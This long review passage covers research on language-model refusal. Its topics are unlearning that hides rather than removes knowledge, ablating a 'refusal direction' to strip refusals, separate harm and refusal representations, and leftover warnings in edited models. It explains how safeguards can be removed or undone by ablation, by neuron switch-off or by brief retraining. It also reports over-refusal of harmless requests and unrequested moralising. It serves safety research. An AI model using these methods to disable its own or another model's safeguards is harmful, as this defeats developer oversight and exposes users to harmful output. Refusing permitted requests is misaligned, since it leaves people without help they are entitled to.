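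When an intervention fails to restore a behaviour, the failure is evidence only about the mechanism it targeted. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small project on models that had supposedly lost some specialised knowledge, first tested whether refusal was hiding that knowledge. In the only model that allowed a clean test, ablating the refusal direction recovered none of it. Ablating a different direction then raised the same model's test score considerably, but the higher score was partly misleading, because fewer than half of the newly correct answers that the project examined came with supporting reasoning.

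### Retraining and counting the steps

In the relearning test, researchers briefly train a model on the behaviour it has supposedly lost and measure how long the behaviour takes to return. That time is meaningful only when compared with the time a model needs to learn the same behaviour for the first time.

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made this comparison for image generators. On handwritten digits, their unlearned model recovered the lost class more slowly than a model retrained without it, which suggests that the information was gone. On celebrity faces, a model unlearned with the same approach recovered faster than the retrained one, so some of the information must have remained. The two unlearned models' images alone would not have revealed this difference.

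A model can also match the reference model's behaviour and still fail the test. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers took a model that had learned the unwanted material and trained it to reproduce the outputs of a reference model that had not. When both were then trained on the material, the imitator learned it significantly faster. A second imitator, started from random weights, did not have this advantage, so the first must have kept something in its weights that its outputs no longer showed.

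Rupa and Andy tested how quickly a network relearns a memorised secret after an edit suppresses it. They trained a very small network, with about 810,000 weights, until it completed one planted sentence with near certainty. They traced the recall to one of the network's 32 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and edited only that head. The probability of the secret fell to about one in 8,000. When they trained on the secret again, the edited network recovered it after one step, compared with two for the unedited network.

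The figure of one step holds for only one of the four places in the network that the researchers edited, so it is weaker evidence of suppression than it sounds. Edits to the other three took two or three steps to reverse. The unedited network is also an odd baseline, since it could already reproduce the secret and had nothing to recover. The comparison lacks a network that was never trained on the secret, which matters because a network this small might learn a single sentence within a few steps anyway.

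A probe on the edited network remained perfectly accurate throughout. Rupa and Andy call this result saturated by construction, because with a single secret the probe has only one memorised item to recognise. A second network, which had memorised nine sequences, was more informative because they could test the probe on sequences it had not seen. They trained this network to imitate a "teacher" of the same design that had never stored any fixed sequence. Recall fell from 98 percent to almost nothing, and the network predicted ordinary text about as well as the teacher did. Yet the probe still identified memorised sequences it had not seen with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent at best on the teacher. The network therefore still differed internally from one that had never memorised the material, even though the two behaved alike.

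Training on background text that never contained the secret did not bring it back. Over 50 steps, the edited network's probability of producing the secret stayed below 0.3 percent, while that of a network started from random weights stayed below 1.6 percent. Anyone who had run only this test would have concluded that the secret was gone. The choice of training data can also cause the opposite error. Feng, Xu and colleagues write in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, so an apparent recovery may be something the model learned during the test.

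A few examples can restore refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ten safety examples undid the effect of fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones in Llama and Qwen models, and reduced the success rate of harmful requests to zero. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) restored refusals with a single example in models that had been trained on harmful material. Both papers tested fine-tuned models, not models with an ablated direction.

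The two-link model shows why speed alone cannot settle the matter. In ordinary training, each link changes in proportion to the remaining error and to the strength of the other link. With a step size of 0.5 and a target of 1,

change in a = 0.5 × (1 − refusal) × b, and change in b = 0.5 × (1 − refusal) × a.

The edited model starts with a = 0 and b = 1, so a rises by 0.5 and refusal goes from 0 to 0.5. In the helpful-only model, the second link, b, rises by the same amount, and refusal again reaches 0.5. Learning is slow only when both links start out very weak, because each link's growth depends on the strength of the other. Refusal then rises from 0.01 to about 0.02. Rapid relearning therefore shows that part of the route was already in place, but not that safety training put it there. A helpful-only assistant that recognises harm from its pretraining might also learn to refuse from ten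 examples. Until someone measures how many examples such an assistant needs, there is no baseline for calling relearning "unusually fast".

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained an edited Llama 3 8B to be safe again, using probes to guide the training. Two of the resulting models scored 0.09 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more harmful replies. After the researchers fine-tuned them on 400 harmless conversations, the scores rose to 0.83 and 0.91. The original Llama 3 8B, with its refusals intact, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

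The new refusals disappeared almost at once, though they should have been about as durable as the original ones if the new training had simply restored the old behaviour. The edit may have destroyed more than the single-direction picture implies. More probably, the training built a new, less durable route to safe answers alongside the old one. In a similar explanation that the paper proposes but does not test, the safety training was a small addition to the edited weights, and later training overrode it. The experiment measured how long the restored safety lasted, not how quickly an edited model relearns to refuse.

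### A classifier in front of an intact capability

Researchers suspected that training hides things more often than it deletes them before most of these experiments were done. Peleg and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues, among others, as evidence that a model can stop recalling facts without losing the underlying knowledge. Later work has mostly supported this, though Mandal and Gottwald's experiments with handwritten digits show that a network sometimes does forget.

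Refusal training may also suppress a behaviour without unlearning it. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (July 2024), Arditi examined RMU, a method meant to remove hazardous knowledge. RMU worked partly by adding meaningless content to the activations whenever a hazardous subject came up. Removing that content restored much of the knowledge, but not all of it. In the comments, a reader who had worked on RMU wondered how to tell unlearning from robust refusal.

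Arditi said he thought of refusal as "an implicit classifier, sitting in front of the model". If a request is classified as harmful, the model refuses. A prompt that causes a harmful request to be classified as harmless gives access to a capability the model already had. Unlearning, as he saw it, is meant to interfere with the capability itself, so that getting past the classifier doesn't help. He added that this was his own way of thinking and that he did not know how it related to the usual meaning of the terms.

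The refusal edit takes little effort because safety training leaves the model able to answer harmful requests and only blocks it from doing so. Suppressing refusal lets the model use that ability again without having to be taught it. The edit cannot supply an ability that the model never had, or one that unlearning has actually removed.

The comparison is less exact as a description of what happens inside the model. The refusal signal travels in the same running sum as everything else the model computes, so refusal has no separate stage in front of the rest. The edit also does not seem to remove the judgement that a request is harmful, since the edited Llama-3 8B could still say which requests called for a refusal. In terms of the comparison, the classifier still gives roughly the right answer, but the model no longer acts on it.

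## What the edited model still recognises

The evidence so far that an edited model still recognises harm is a few replies from one Llama model. A better test has to separate whether a request is harmful from whether the model refuses it. These normally go together, so the informative cases are those where a model mistakenly accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

### Two tokens, two kinds of cluster

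In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues studied these mistakes in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Chat software adds a few fixed markers after the user's words to show the model that the user has finished and the assistant's turn has begun. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last marker, just before the reply starts. Activations at both positions can reflect the whole request.

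Without the markers, Llama 3's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 96.0 to 58.9 percent, and the other two models' rates fell by about 15 and 17 percentage points. This suggested that much of the decision to refuse forms while the model processes the markers.

At each of the two tokens, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model had refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it had accepted. They then compared the activation x for each mistake with both averages:

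s = cos(x, refused harmful) − cos(x, accepted harmless),

where cos is cosine similarity. If the two similarities were 0.7 and 0.5, s would be 0.2, which places the request nearer the refused harmful ones. The mistakes fell on opposite sides at the two tokens.

| Mistake | Closer to, at the end of the request | Closer to, at the last marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
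| Harmless request, refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Llama 3 refused some harmless requests, such as one to explain how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy. On average, the activations for these requests grouped with those for other harmless requests at the end of the request, but with those for other refused requests at the last marker. Activations therefore seem to group by harm at the end of the request and by refusal at the last marker.

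However, clusters are weak evidence about cause, because the model may not use the difference between them. The accepted and refused requests could also differ in other ways. The models refused nearly everything in the main collections of harmful requests, so the researchers had to take many of the accepted harmful requests from another collection with a different mix of topics.

### A question that reverses the answer

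The researchers next computed a harmfulness direction from the average activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from those at the last marker. Adding either one to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse, even though the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Llama 3 refused up to 94 percent of harmless requests with the harmfulness direction added and up to 100 percent with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. This result doesn't show whether the harmfulness direction changes how the model classifies a request or is just a second way to trigger a refusal.

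Zhao and colleagues designed a task to test whether a direction only triggers refusal or makes a request register as harmful. After each request they added a question, such as whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which also resembles a refusal. A direction that only triggers refusal should therefore leave that answer unchanged, while one that makes the request register as harmful should change it to "Certainly".

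In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left "No" unchanged. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama 3 behaved similarly.

This is stronger evidence than the clusters because the researchers changed the signal and saw the answer change. It also shows that the harmfulness direction is not just a weaker copy of the refusal direction, since a copy would have pushed the answer towards "No".

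The task provides less evidence about the refusal direction. If that direction simply favours words like "No", it would keep the answer at "No" even if it also made the request seem more harmful, and the two effects would be indistinguishable. The comparison was also uneven, because the harmfulness direction was applied only to the tokens before the added question, while the refusal direction was applied to the whole input. The refusal direction had done almost nothing when limited to the earlier tokens. The researchers also had to adapt the question's wording to each model, because small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. They describe the work as an existence proof, and they tested no model above eight billion weights.

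### How well the models recognise harm

The models' representations of harm vary more by category than their representations of refusal, so different judgements of harm appear to lead to much the same refusal. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for different categories of harm in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. Subtracting that harmfulness direction from requests in the same category made the model answer "No" every time. Subtracting the one for political campaigning did so only 32 percent of the time.

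Recognition is far from perfect, though. The researchers averaged the score at the end of each request over the layers and labelled the request harmful if the average was above zero. This caught 93.9 percent of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59.3 percent of those accepted by Llama 3 and 54.6 percent of those accepted by Qwen2. Some of the misses may be due to a badly placed threshold, which the researchers acknowledge need not be zero. But Llama 3 and Qwen2 may also have accepted many harmful requests because they did not recognise them as harmful.

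When the researchers used 50 to 400 examples to retrain models to comply, the models began accepting new harmful requests, but their harm scores for those requests barely changed. An edited model is in a similar situation, although retraining is a different intervention from ablation.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a similar division by a different method. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, they looked for the individual weights that support producing harmful content, refusing to produce it, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting that it is. The four sets of weights hardly overlapped. Deleting the weights for harmful generation, at most about one in 100,000, sharply reduced the harmful content that models produced, even after the researchers had disabled refusal, and the models could still detect and explain harm. Deleting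 the weights for refusal removed refusals but left harmful generation intact. This pattern, which neurologists call a double dissociation, is better evidence for separate mechanisms than damage in one direction, which could mean only that one task is harder than the other. The experiments included models with up to 32 billion weights.

*HARC* (2026) reports that the angle between the harm and refusal directions varies from layer to layer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and that the two are distinct only in certain layers. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a weak harm signal in the middle layers and a much larger change associated with refusal in the late layers. The cosine similarity between the two was at most 0.10.

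### When moral content and refusal form

A model learns to recognise harm, but it can also judge whether a lie was justified or a bargain was fair. Orion Reblitz-Richardson's *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* examines whether refusal draws on this wider moral knowledge. Most of the work used Olmo 3 7B because its developers released copies saved throughout training.

Reblitz-Richardson computed three directions that separate morally loaded texts from neutral ones, using stories about everyday conduct, fables and short moral statements. The paper calls the set of all activations that combine these directions the moral subspace. After only 1,000 training steps, this subspace had a similarity of 0.869 to the fully trained version, and by the end of pretraining the similarity was 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and the later stages hardly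 moved it. A probe identified moral content with perfect accuracy at all 25 points examined.

Refusal developed differently. The base model had a direction separating harmful requests from harmless ones, but its cosine similarity to the final refusal direction was only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. Chance would rarely produce a similarity above 0.07, so the base model contained a weak precursor. The similarity did not grow over the last part of pretraining. This suggests that most of the refusal decision developed during post-training.

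This can be true even though Arditi and colleagues found that base models already have the refusal direction. Two groups of requests can differ reliably along the chat model's direction even when most of the difference between them lies along other directions. But the low similarity makes it less certain that a helpful-only assistant would have the same refusal signal as an ordinary chat model.

### What the refusal decision depends on

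The paper's central experiment tests which information affects refusal. It uses pairs of similar requests with opposite moral status, such as one about embezzling from an employer and one about handling the employer's money honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activations from one request into the other and measured how far two internal signals moved, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. Copying everything gives the full effect. Copying only the content along k moral directions gives a share of it:

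R(k) = change after copying k moral directions ÷ change after copying everything.

If a decision draws on moral content broadly, R should keep rising as k grows. In Olmo 3, R kept rising for judgement but not for refusal, for which there were 42 pairs.

| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
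| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, more than copying all 16 moral directions together. The paper concludes that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on a narrow harm signal and not on most of the moral content the model uses to judge right and wrong. If so, this would explain how the edit can remove refusal without disturbing moral judgement.

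The numbers do not fully support the first half of that conclusion. If the harm direction accounts for a third of the effect, two thirds came from something the experiment did not identify. The gap between judgement and refusal is also less certain than it appears in the table. The two shares differed by 0.21, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and the paper estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to establish whether there is a real difference. Olmo 3 is also not an ideal model for this experiment, because it refused only about 17 percent of the most clearly ill-intentioned requests in a related test. The experiment measured internal signals and did not check whether the replies changed.

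In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, copying moral content at a comparable depth reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to draw on moral content about as broadly as judgement does. Qwen2.5 7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to draw a conclusion.

### Moral judgement after the edit

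Reblitz-Richardson then ablated the refusal direction in three of the models and tested them on harmful requests that had not been used to compute that direction. The models also chose between answers to 48 moral scenarios before and after the edit.

| Model | Share of harmful requests refused | Share of moral scenarios judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.575 → 0 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0 → 0 | 0.875 → 0.812 |
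| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.900 → 0.475 | 0.75 → 0.604 |

The main text of the paper gives different figures for Olmo 3, with refusals falling from 0.25 to 0 and moral judgement from 0.75 to 0.73. Refusals start lower here than the 0.575 in the table because this test mixed harmful requests with borderline ones, which the model was more willing to answer. The table's figure covers only the held-out harmful requests. A third figure, 0.62, is for those same held-out requests under a different testing set-up. The starting figures differ because the tests differ, not because any of them was corrected, so each result after ablation should be compared only with the starting figure from the same test.

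The changes in Olmo 3's moral judgement are very small on both tests. With 48 scenarios, a fall from 0.75 to 0.73 is one fewer correct answer, and a rise to 0.79 is two more. Qwen gave three fewer correct answers, which was within the range that ablating random directions produced. These results support the claim that moral judgement survives the edit in those two models, although a test this short could miss a modest decline.

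Llama lost seven correct answers after the edit, while ablating random directions of the same size left its accuracy at about 0.75. With the edit at half strength, Llama still refused 90 percent of the harmful requests but had already lost four correct answers, so the loss of judgement did not follow from the loss of refusals. This fits the earlier result that refusal in Llama draws on broad moral content, because ablating a direction that carries such content would remove some of it.

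Ablation did not always reduce refusals, even in models where the table shows zero. A more limited form of ablation raised Olmo 3's refusals from 62 to 78 of 100 requests. The model refused 33 requests it had previously accepted and accepted 17 it had previously refused, while ablating random directions changed none of its decisions. In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, no single direction removed refusal. One reversed 4 percent of refusals, and another removed far more but made the model's text incoherent.

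The paper bases its explanation of why the families differ on a handful of models that also differ in size, training and design. Its sole author fixed the main analysis rules in advance and published the underlying data, which makes the results easier to check. But the only replication of the central experiment is the author's own, with 19 additional pairs on the same model.

### What a probe cannot show

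Probes for moral content stayed perfectly accurate in all three edited models, even in Llama, whose moral judgements had become noticeably worse. Llama still encoded the moral content but used it less well when making judgements.

This can happen because a probe can rely on patterns that later layers do not use. Similarly, an accountant could work out who was at a shop's till from the staff rota and the times on the receipts, even though the till does not use that information to calculate the price.

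High probe accuracy may also reflect vocabulary rather than moral understanding. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, examined a common test in which a probe distinguishes sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A word-counting classifier reached 86 percent accuracy on these pairs. Harder pairs changed only the context of the action, so that someone lied either to protect a brother or to humiliate him. A probe trained on some kinds of context and tested on another reached 84.8 percent, compared with 59.8 percent for word counting. Even the small base model tested, with about one billion weights, therefore represented more than moral vocabulary.

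A perfect score can also hide damage, because probe accuracy can stay at 100 percent while the underlying signal weakens. Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of a model on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text without moral content. Probe accuracy was almost identical in all three. But after adjusting for the overall size of the activations, the copy trained on repeated statements withstood about a quarter less random noise before the probe failed, though its difference from the copy trained on fables was only just statistically detectable. No comparable noise test has measured how robust moral content is after ablation, so the unchanged probe scores do not show that the edit left it untouched.

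Olmo 3's answers to the moral scenarios are more convincing than its probe scores, even though there were only 48 of them, because they show the model using the information.

### Recognising harm and caring about it

Zhao and colleagues call their harm score the model's "belief" that a request is harmful. The score is an average of differences between cosine similarities, and a high value does not imply that the model tends to prevent the harm. A model that cared about harm, in the sense that matters for safety, would reliably act differently when it recognised harm, including when nobody had asked for a moral opinion.

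Recognising the moral content of a situation seems to have done little to restrain Olmo 3 even before the edit. According to Reblitz-Richardson, the model complied 77 percent of the time when it had understood that content and 73 percent of the time when it had not.

A refusal is also weak evidence that a model has recognised harm. Llama 3 refused the harmless question about trading options, and harmless requests that were refused tended to have low harm scores. A model can refuse a request just because a word in it resembles those in requests it learned to refuse.

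The models that Orgad and colleagues altered had largely lost the ability to produce harmful content but could still recognise and explain harm. A model with its refusal direction ablated may recognise harm just as well and still produce the content, so asking a model whether a request is harmful would not reliably distinguish the two kinds of model.

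## Why warnings and lectures can persist

Suppose someone doesn't feel like going to a cousin's barbecue and asks a chat model for an excuse. The model might reply in any of these ways.

| Kind of reply | Invented wording | Gives an excuse? | Has a stock refusal phrase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help you deceive your family." | No | Yes |
| Deflection | "Family gatherings can be tiring. Being open about how you feel often brings people closer." | No | No |
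| Answer with a warning | "Tell her your boiler has broken and the engineer is coming at two. Small lies can damage trust, though." | Yes | No |
| Plain answer | "Tell her your boiler has broken and the engineer is coming at two." | Yes | No |

Both answers count as "no refusal", although one includes a moral comment. The deflection may count as "no refusal" too if the test only checks for an explicit "I can't", even though it leaves the person without an excuse. A model can therefore have a refusal rate of zero and still moralise in every reply.

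If an edited model made the remark about small lies, the remark would be a residual warning. A lecture is a longer warning that can accompany the answer the user asked for or replace it.

An edited model may still give warnings for several reasons. It may still detect harm and write accordingly. The edit may not reach some components of refusal wording. The model may have learned to add cautions from ordinary helpful text, or the edit may have been incomplete. Some of the evidence may also come from tests that misclassify replies. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same model.

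### The parts of a refusal

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses chat models' refusals using linguistic research on how people turn down requests without giving offence. Its coders first decide whether a reply delivers all, part or none of what the user wanted. They ignore any statement of agreement or refusal, so a reply that opens with "I can't help with that" and then provides what the user wanted counts as compliance.

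If the reply provides nothing that was requested, the coders record whether it cites inability, the developer's policy, ethics or no reason. They also note whether the refusal is explicit or implied and check for 11 optional features, including an apology, criticism of the request, a general moral principle and a safer alternative. They count "As an AI" as a mention of the model's role, never as a reason by itself.

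Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, and 77 percent of the replies delivered nothing the user had requested. Of those replies, 70 percent gave an ethical reason and 23 percent gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 percent of its refusals, while Llama 3.1 8B gave no reason in 77 percent of its refusals. Many recent models therefore combine a "no" with a moral judgement when they refuse, and an edit that removed the "no" could leave the judgement in place.

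The coders describe the wording of a reply only when it fails to comply. The boiler excuse would get the same label with or without the remark about trust. Someone could extend the scheme to compliant replies, but lectures are harder to code than refusals. Li and colleagues measured agreement between two AI judges on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.87 on what a reply delivered, but only 0.41 on whether it steered the user towards a morally better course.

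### The nearest thing to a count

A search of preprints found no direct count of warnings from models with an ablated refusal direction. The nearest result is in *Perturbation Probing* (2026), in which Liu, Li and Wu switched off 50 neurons (individual units inside a layer) in Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba. The model has about 350,000 neurons of the kind they studied. They looked for ones that strongly affected whether a reply began with a refusing word such as "Sorry" or an agreeing one such as "Sure".

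The researchers then gave the altered model 520 harmful requests. In 296 cases (57 percent), it replaced its usual refusal phrase with a warning such as "This is illegal and unethical" and then discussed legal consequences. In another 96, it hedged in ways that were hard to classify. It complied with only three requests, each time including a disclaimer about illegality.

Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons control the form of a refusal, not whether the model refuses. Their selection method made that result more likely, because they picked neurons for their effect on the first word of a reply, and such neurons may have little influence on the rest of it.

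The result also does not carry over directly to edited models. Ablating the refusal direction in Llama-3 8B made most of its replies unsafe, whereas almost none of the replies here were unsafe. The 296 warnings replaced an answer, as the remarks about family gatherings did in the invented deflection. Only the three compliant replies combined an answer with a warning, and three is too few to estimate how often an edited model does this.

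### Recognition that still affects the reply

Edited models can often still recognise a harmful request, and Zhao and colleagues found that the internal signals for harm and refusal can change independently. After editing removes the refusal signal, the harm signal might still make words such as "illegal" or "risk" more likely. The model would then include a warning but still answer the request.

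How much recognising harm affects what a model writes seems to depend on how the question is asked. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) reports that an edited Qwen-2.5 model almost always answered "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong, yet could still classify harmful situations correctly in a multiple-choice test. If the edit had only made the model less likely to use refusal words, "no" would have become less common, so the edit must have done more than that. It seems to have made the model more lenient when stating a judgment, while leaving it able to use its knowledge of harm in a multiple-choice format.

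The same paper reports that edited Llama-based models could rebuild safeguards by criticising their own replies. Recognising harm could evidently still change what those models wrote, but the researchers had added the self-criticism as a separate step. Residual warnings appear without anyone asking for them, so this is only indirect evidence that recognition causes them.

If the warnings come from the model recognising harm, they should appear when a request is harmful, not merely when it contains alarming words. An edited Llama 3 should warn about a plan to defraud pensioners but not about "strangling" options, the trading strategy it sometimes refused to explain before the edit. Weakening the harm signal should also make warnings rarer, even in a model that has already stopped refusing. Testing either prediction would require counting warnings in edited models.

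### Wording with components of its own

A second possibility is that the refusal and the language around it depend on partly different components. Khindkar and Povarova found signs of this in Gemma 2 9B when they suppressed features linked to harmful requests late in the network. Some replies changed from the first person to the third. Instead of "I cannot provide instructions", the model wrote "This is a dangerous request" or described how toxic a substance was. The most active features at that depth related to apologies, regret and safety warnings, while those earlier in the network related to subjects such as chemical reactions and step-by-step guides.

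The researchers give examples of this change of person but don't count how often it happens. They did count results for requests to reveal the model's own instructions. An AI judge sorted the replies to 20 such requests before and after the researchers suppressed features linked to questions about the model.

| | Refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65% (13 replies) | 35% (7) | 0% (0) |
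| After | 40% (8) | 50% (10) | 10% (2) |

Refusals fell by five and deflections rose by three, so most of the lost refusals turned into a softer way of withholding the same information. What the model disclosed changed much less than how it declined. Its average compliance rose by only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 5, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.55.

Each test used only 10 to 20 requests, and all the models belonged to the Gemma 2 family. The researchers suppressed a large set of learned features, whereas the standard edit ablates a single direction. Their results show that the form of a refusal can change while the model still declines, but not how often a model with an ablated direction gives warnings.

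The directions that Joad and colleagues added also differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, and some produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers. Some of the features specific to certain types of refusal were associated with legal disclaimers. If a disclaimer has its own feature, removing what all refusals share might leave the disclaimer in place. But the researchers studied these styles in replies that refused, so they did not test whether the style remains when the model stops refusing.

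Training experiments provide cleaner evidence that a model can learn to lecture without learning to refuse. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each sample refusal in a safety dataset into a stock statement, such as "I can't help with that", and the reason for it. They then fine-tuned base models on ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. The safety examples contained only the statements for some models, only the reasons for others, and both for the rest.

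Models trained only on the reasons responded to harmful requests with warnings. Asked how to blow up a house, one replied that doing so was illegal and dangerous but never said that it was declining. In the two models whose results the paper reports most fully, training on reasons alone prevented compliance nearly as well as training on both parts. The models complied with 2 to 6 percent of harmful requests after training on reasons alone, compared with 0 to 2 percent after training on both.

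Training on reasons alone also reduced mistaken refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to blow up a balloon. Llama 3.1 8B answered 71 percent of one set of these requests after training on reasons alone, and 39 percent after training on both parts. Kim and Kim conclude that stock statements teach a model to react to surface features of a request. Reasons seem to depend more on what the request means, which suggests that warnings may depend more than refusals on the model recognising harm.

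None of these models had its refusal direction ablated. Kim and Kim also found that most replies in the original dataset contained both a statement and a reason. A model that learns both from the same sentences may produce them through shared components, so removing one could remove the other.

If the warnings are leftover reasons for refusing, an edited model should give the same kind of reasons it gave before the edit. In Li and colleagues' data, Llama 3.1 8B usually refuses without a reason, while Qwen3 32B gives an ethical reason in 75 percent of its refusals, so Qwen3 should lecture more than Llama after the edit. If the warnings instead come from the model recognising harm, the difference should depend on how well each model recognises it.

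### Cautions learned from ordinary text

A medicine leaflet lists side effects, a chainsaw manual tells the reader to wear goggles, and a recipe for kidney beans explains why they need boiling. None of these warnings is a refusal. A language model trained on such texts may learn to add cautions on certain subjects, and helpful sample replies in post-training may reinforce the habit. If so, the caution is part of the answer, and there is no particular reason to expect an edit aimed at refusal to remove it.

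No study of edited models has established this hypothesis. Liu and colleagues favour a version of it for the warnings they observed. The warnings persisted when they switched off up to 500 neurons, ten times as many as in the main experiment, so they infer that the warnings come from pretraining. But the result shows only that the warnings do not depend on those 500 neurons. Safety training could have produced them through other parts of the network. A comparison with the base model would be more informative, though base models are hard to test because they often fail to answer questions.

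Evidence about where the cautious words come from is mixed. Lin and colleagues found "However" and "Remember" among the words that chat models produced but their base models ranked low. This suggests that the words come from post-training, but not from safety training in particular, because they could equally have come from sample replies about medicines or chainsaws.

On this hypothesis, the edit should hardly change the cautions in answers to harmless requests. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, partly tested this by comparing edited and original models from the Gemma and Qwen families on a betting task in which the originals made 10,800 decisions and never refused. When they criticised their own decisions, the edited models used fewer words expressing uncertainty and made more concessions to the opposing view, so the refusal edit can affect cautious language.

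The finding is only weak evidence against a strict version of the hypothesis. Doubt about a bet is different from a warning that bleach is dangerous, and Fafuła describes this part of the analysis as exploratory, meaning he had not predicted the result.

Kim and Kim's method could provide a better test. Someone could train a base model on refusals without reasons, remove every warning from the ordinary sample replies, and then ablate the refusal direction. Any warnings that remained would almost certainly have come from pretraining. If the warnings disappeared, they must depend on post-training or on the direction itself.

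### An incomplete edit

The edit may also leave part of the refusal signal in place. In Joad and colleagues' mixed test, ablating a direction computed from all 11 types of refusal stopped most refusals in Gemma 2 9B, but no direction computed from a single type stopped more than about 14 percent. What remains after an edit can therefore depend on which types of refusal were used to compute the direction. In Reblitz-Richardson's test, Llama 3.1 8B still refused nearly half of the harmful requests even after the standard edit.

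A refusal signal too weak to prevent a reply might still affect its tone. Suppose a model refuses when the total signal, summed over all the directions that carry it, exceeds 1, and adds a warning when the total exceeds 0.3. An edit that lowers the total from 2 to 0.5 would eliminate refusals but leave warnings. These thresholds are invented, and real models may not have any, but the example shows how an incomplete edit could still reduce the refusal rate to zero.

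Khindkar and Povarova found something like this middle ground. Gemma 2 9B initially refused all 20 harmful requests. After they suppressed harm-related features late in the network, it refused 15, deflected three, and did neither with the remaining two. Some deflections discussed legality and risk without giving the harmful content. With so few replies, it is hard to tell whether the deflections came from a weakened signal or from separate components that control wording.

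An incomplete edit should produce warnings and occasional refusals in the same models, and both should become rarer as the edit becomes more thorough. Liu and colleagues' results don't fit this well. On a set of 200 harmful requests, switching off 50 neurons reduced the model's preference for a refusing first word by 57 percent, and switching off 200 reduced it by 71 percent. The warnings persisted even with 500 switched off. But all of those neurons are in one type of component, and the researchers think the warnings depend on other types, so the edit may have stayed incomplete however many of these neurons were switched off.

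A model's replies may also be cautious because of the instructions it receives, not only because of its weights. The default system prompt seems to have had this effect on edited Llama-2 models.

### Replies in the wrong category

Arditi and colleagues scored refusals by checking only for stock phrases. This method is quick and reproducible, but it can misclassify responses. An answer that begins "As an AI, I'd urge caution" and then provides everything the user wanted counts as a refusal because "As an AI" is one of the phrases, while a lecture that provides nothing counts as a non-refusal if it uses none of them.

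The two errors can cancel out in the total and make a bad measure look accurate. Suppose an edited model writes 100 replies to harmful requests.

| Invented replies | Number | Phrase matching | What the reply delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 60 | Not a refusal | Compliance |
| Answers with a caution that includes "As an AI" | 20 | Refusal | Compliance |
| Lectures without a stock phrase or an answer | 15 | Not a refusal | Non-compliance |
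| Ordinary refusals | 5 | Refusal | Non-compliance |

Phrase matching finds 25 refusals, while a reader who checks what each reply delivers finds 20 failures to comply. Only five replies appear in both counts, even though the totals are similar. Neither total shows that a quarter of the 80 answers came with a caution.

Khindkar and Povarova ran into this problem when they tested requests for the model's instructions. A classifier based on word sequences showed refusals falling to 35 percent, but the AI judge found that the model still refused or deflected 90 percent of the time. The classifier was mostly detecting the loss of formal phrasing.

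Liu and colleagues' work may have a similar problem. In a preliminary test of 14 harmful requests that Qwen3 4B had refused, switching off the 50 neurons changed 12 replies to "compliance". In the larger test, the same intervention produced only three compliant replies to 520 requests. The requests were different, and the preliminary test stopped each reply after 60 tokens, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a gap that wide is hard to explain unless the preliminary test counted warnings as compliance.

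Phrase lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90 percent of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in no more than 4 percent from those released by early 2026. Apologies still appeared in 61 percent of refusals from Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model. Searching for "I'm sorry" would therefore make one model seem to refuse more than another when they differed only in how often they apologised. "I can't" is a safer marker for now, since 90 percent of refusals in the study were explicit.

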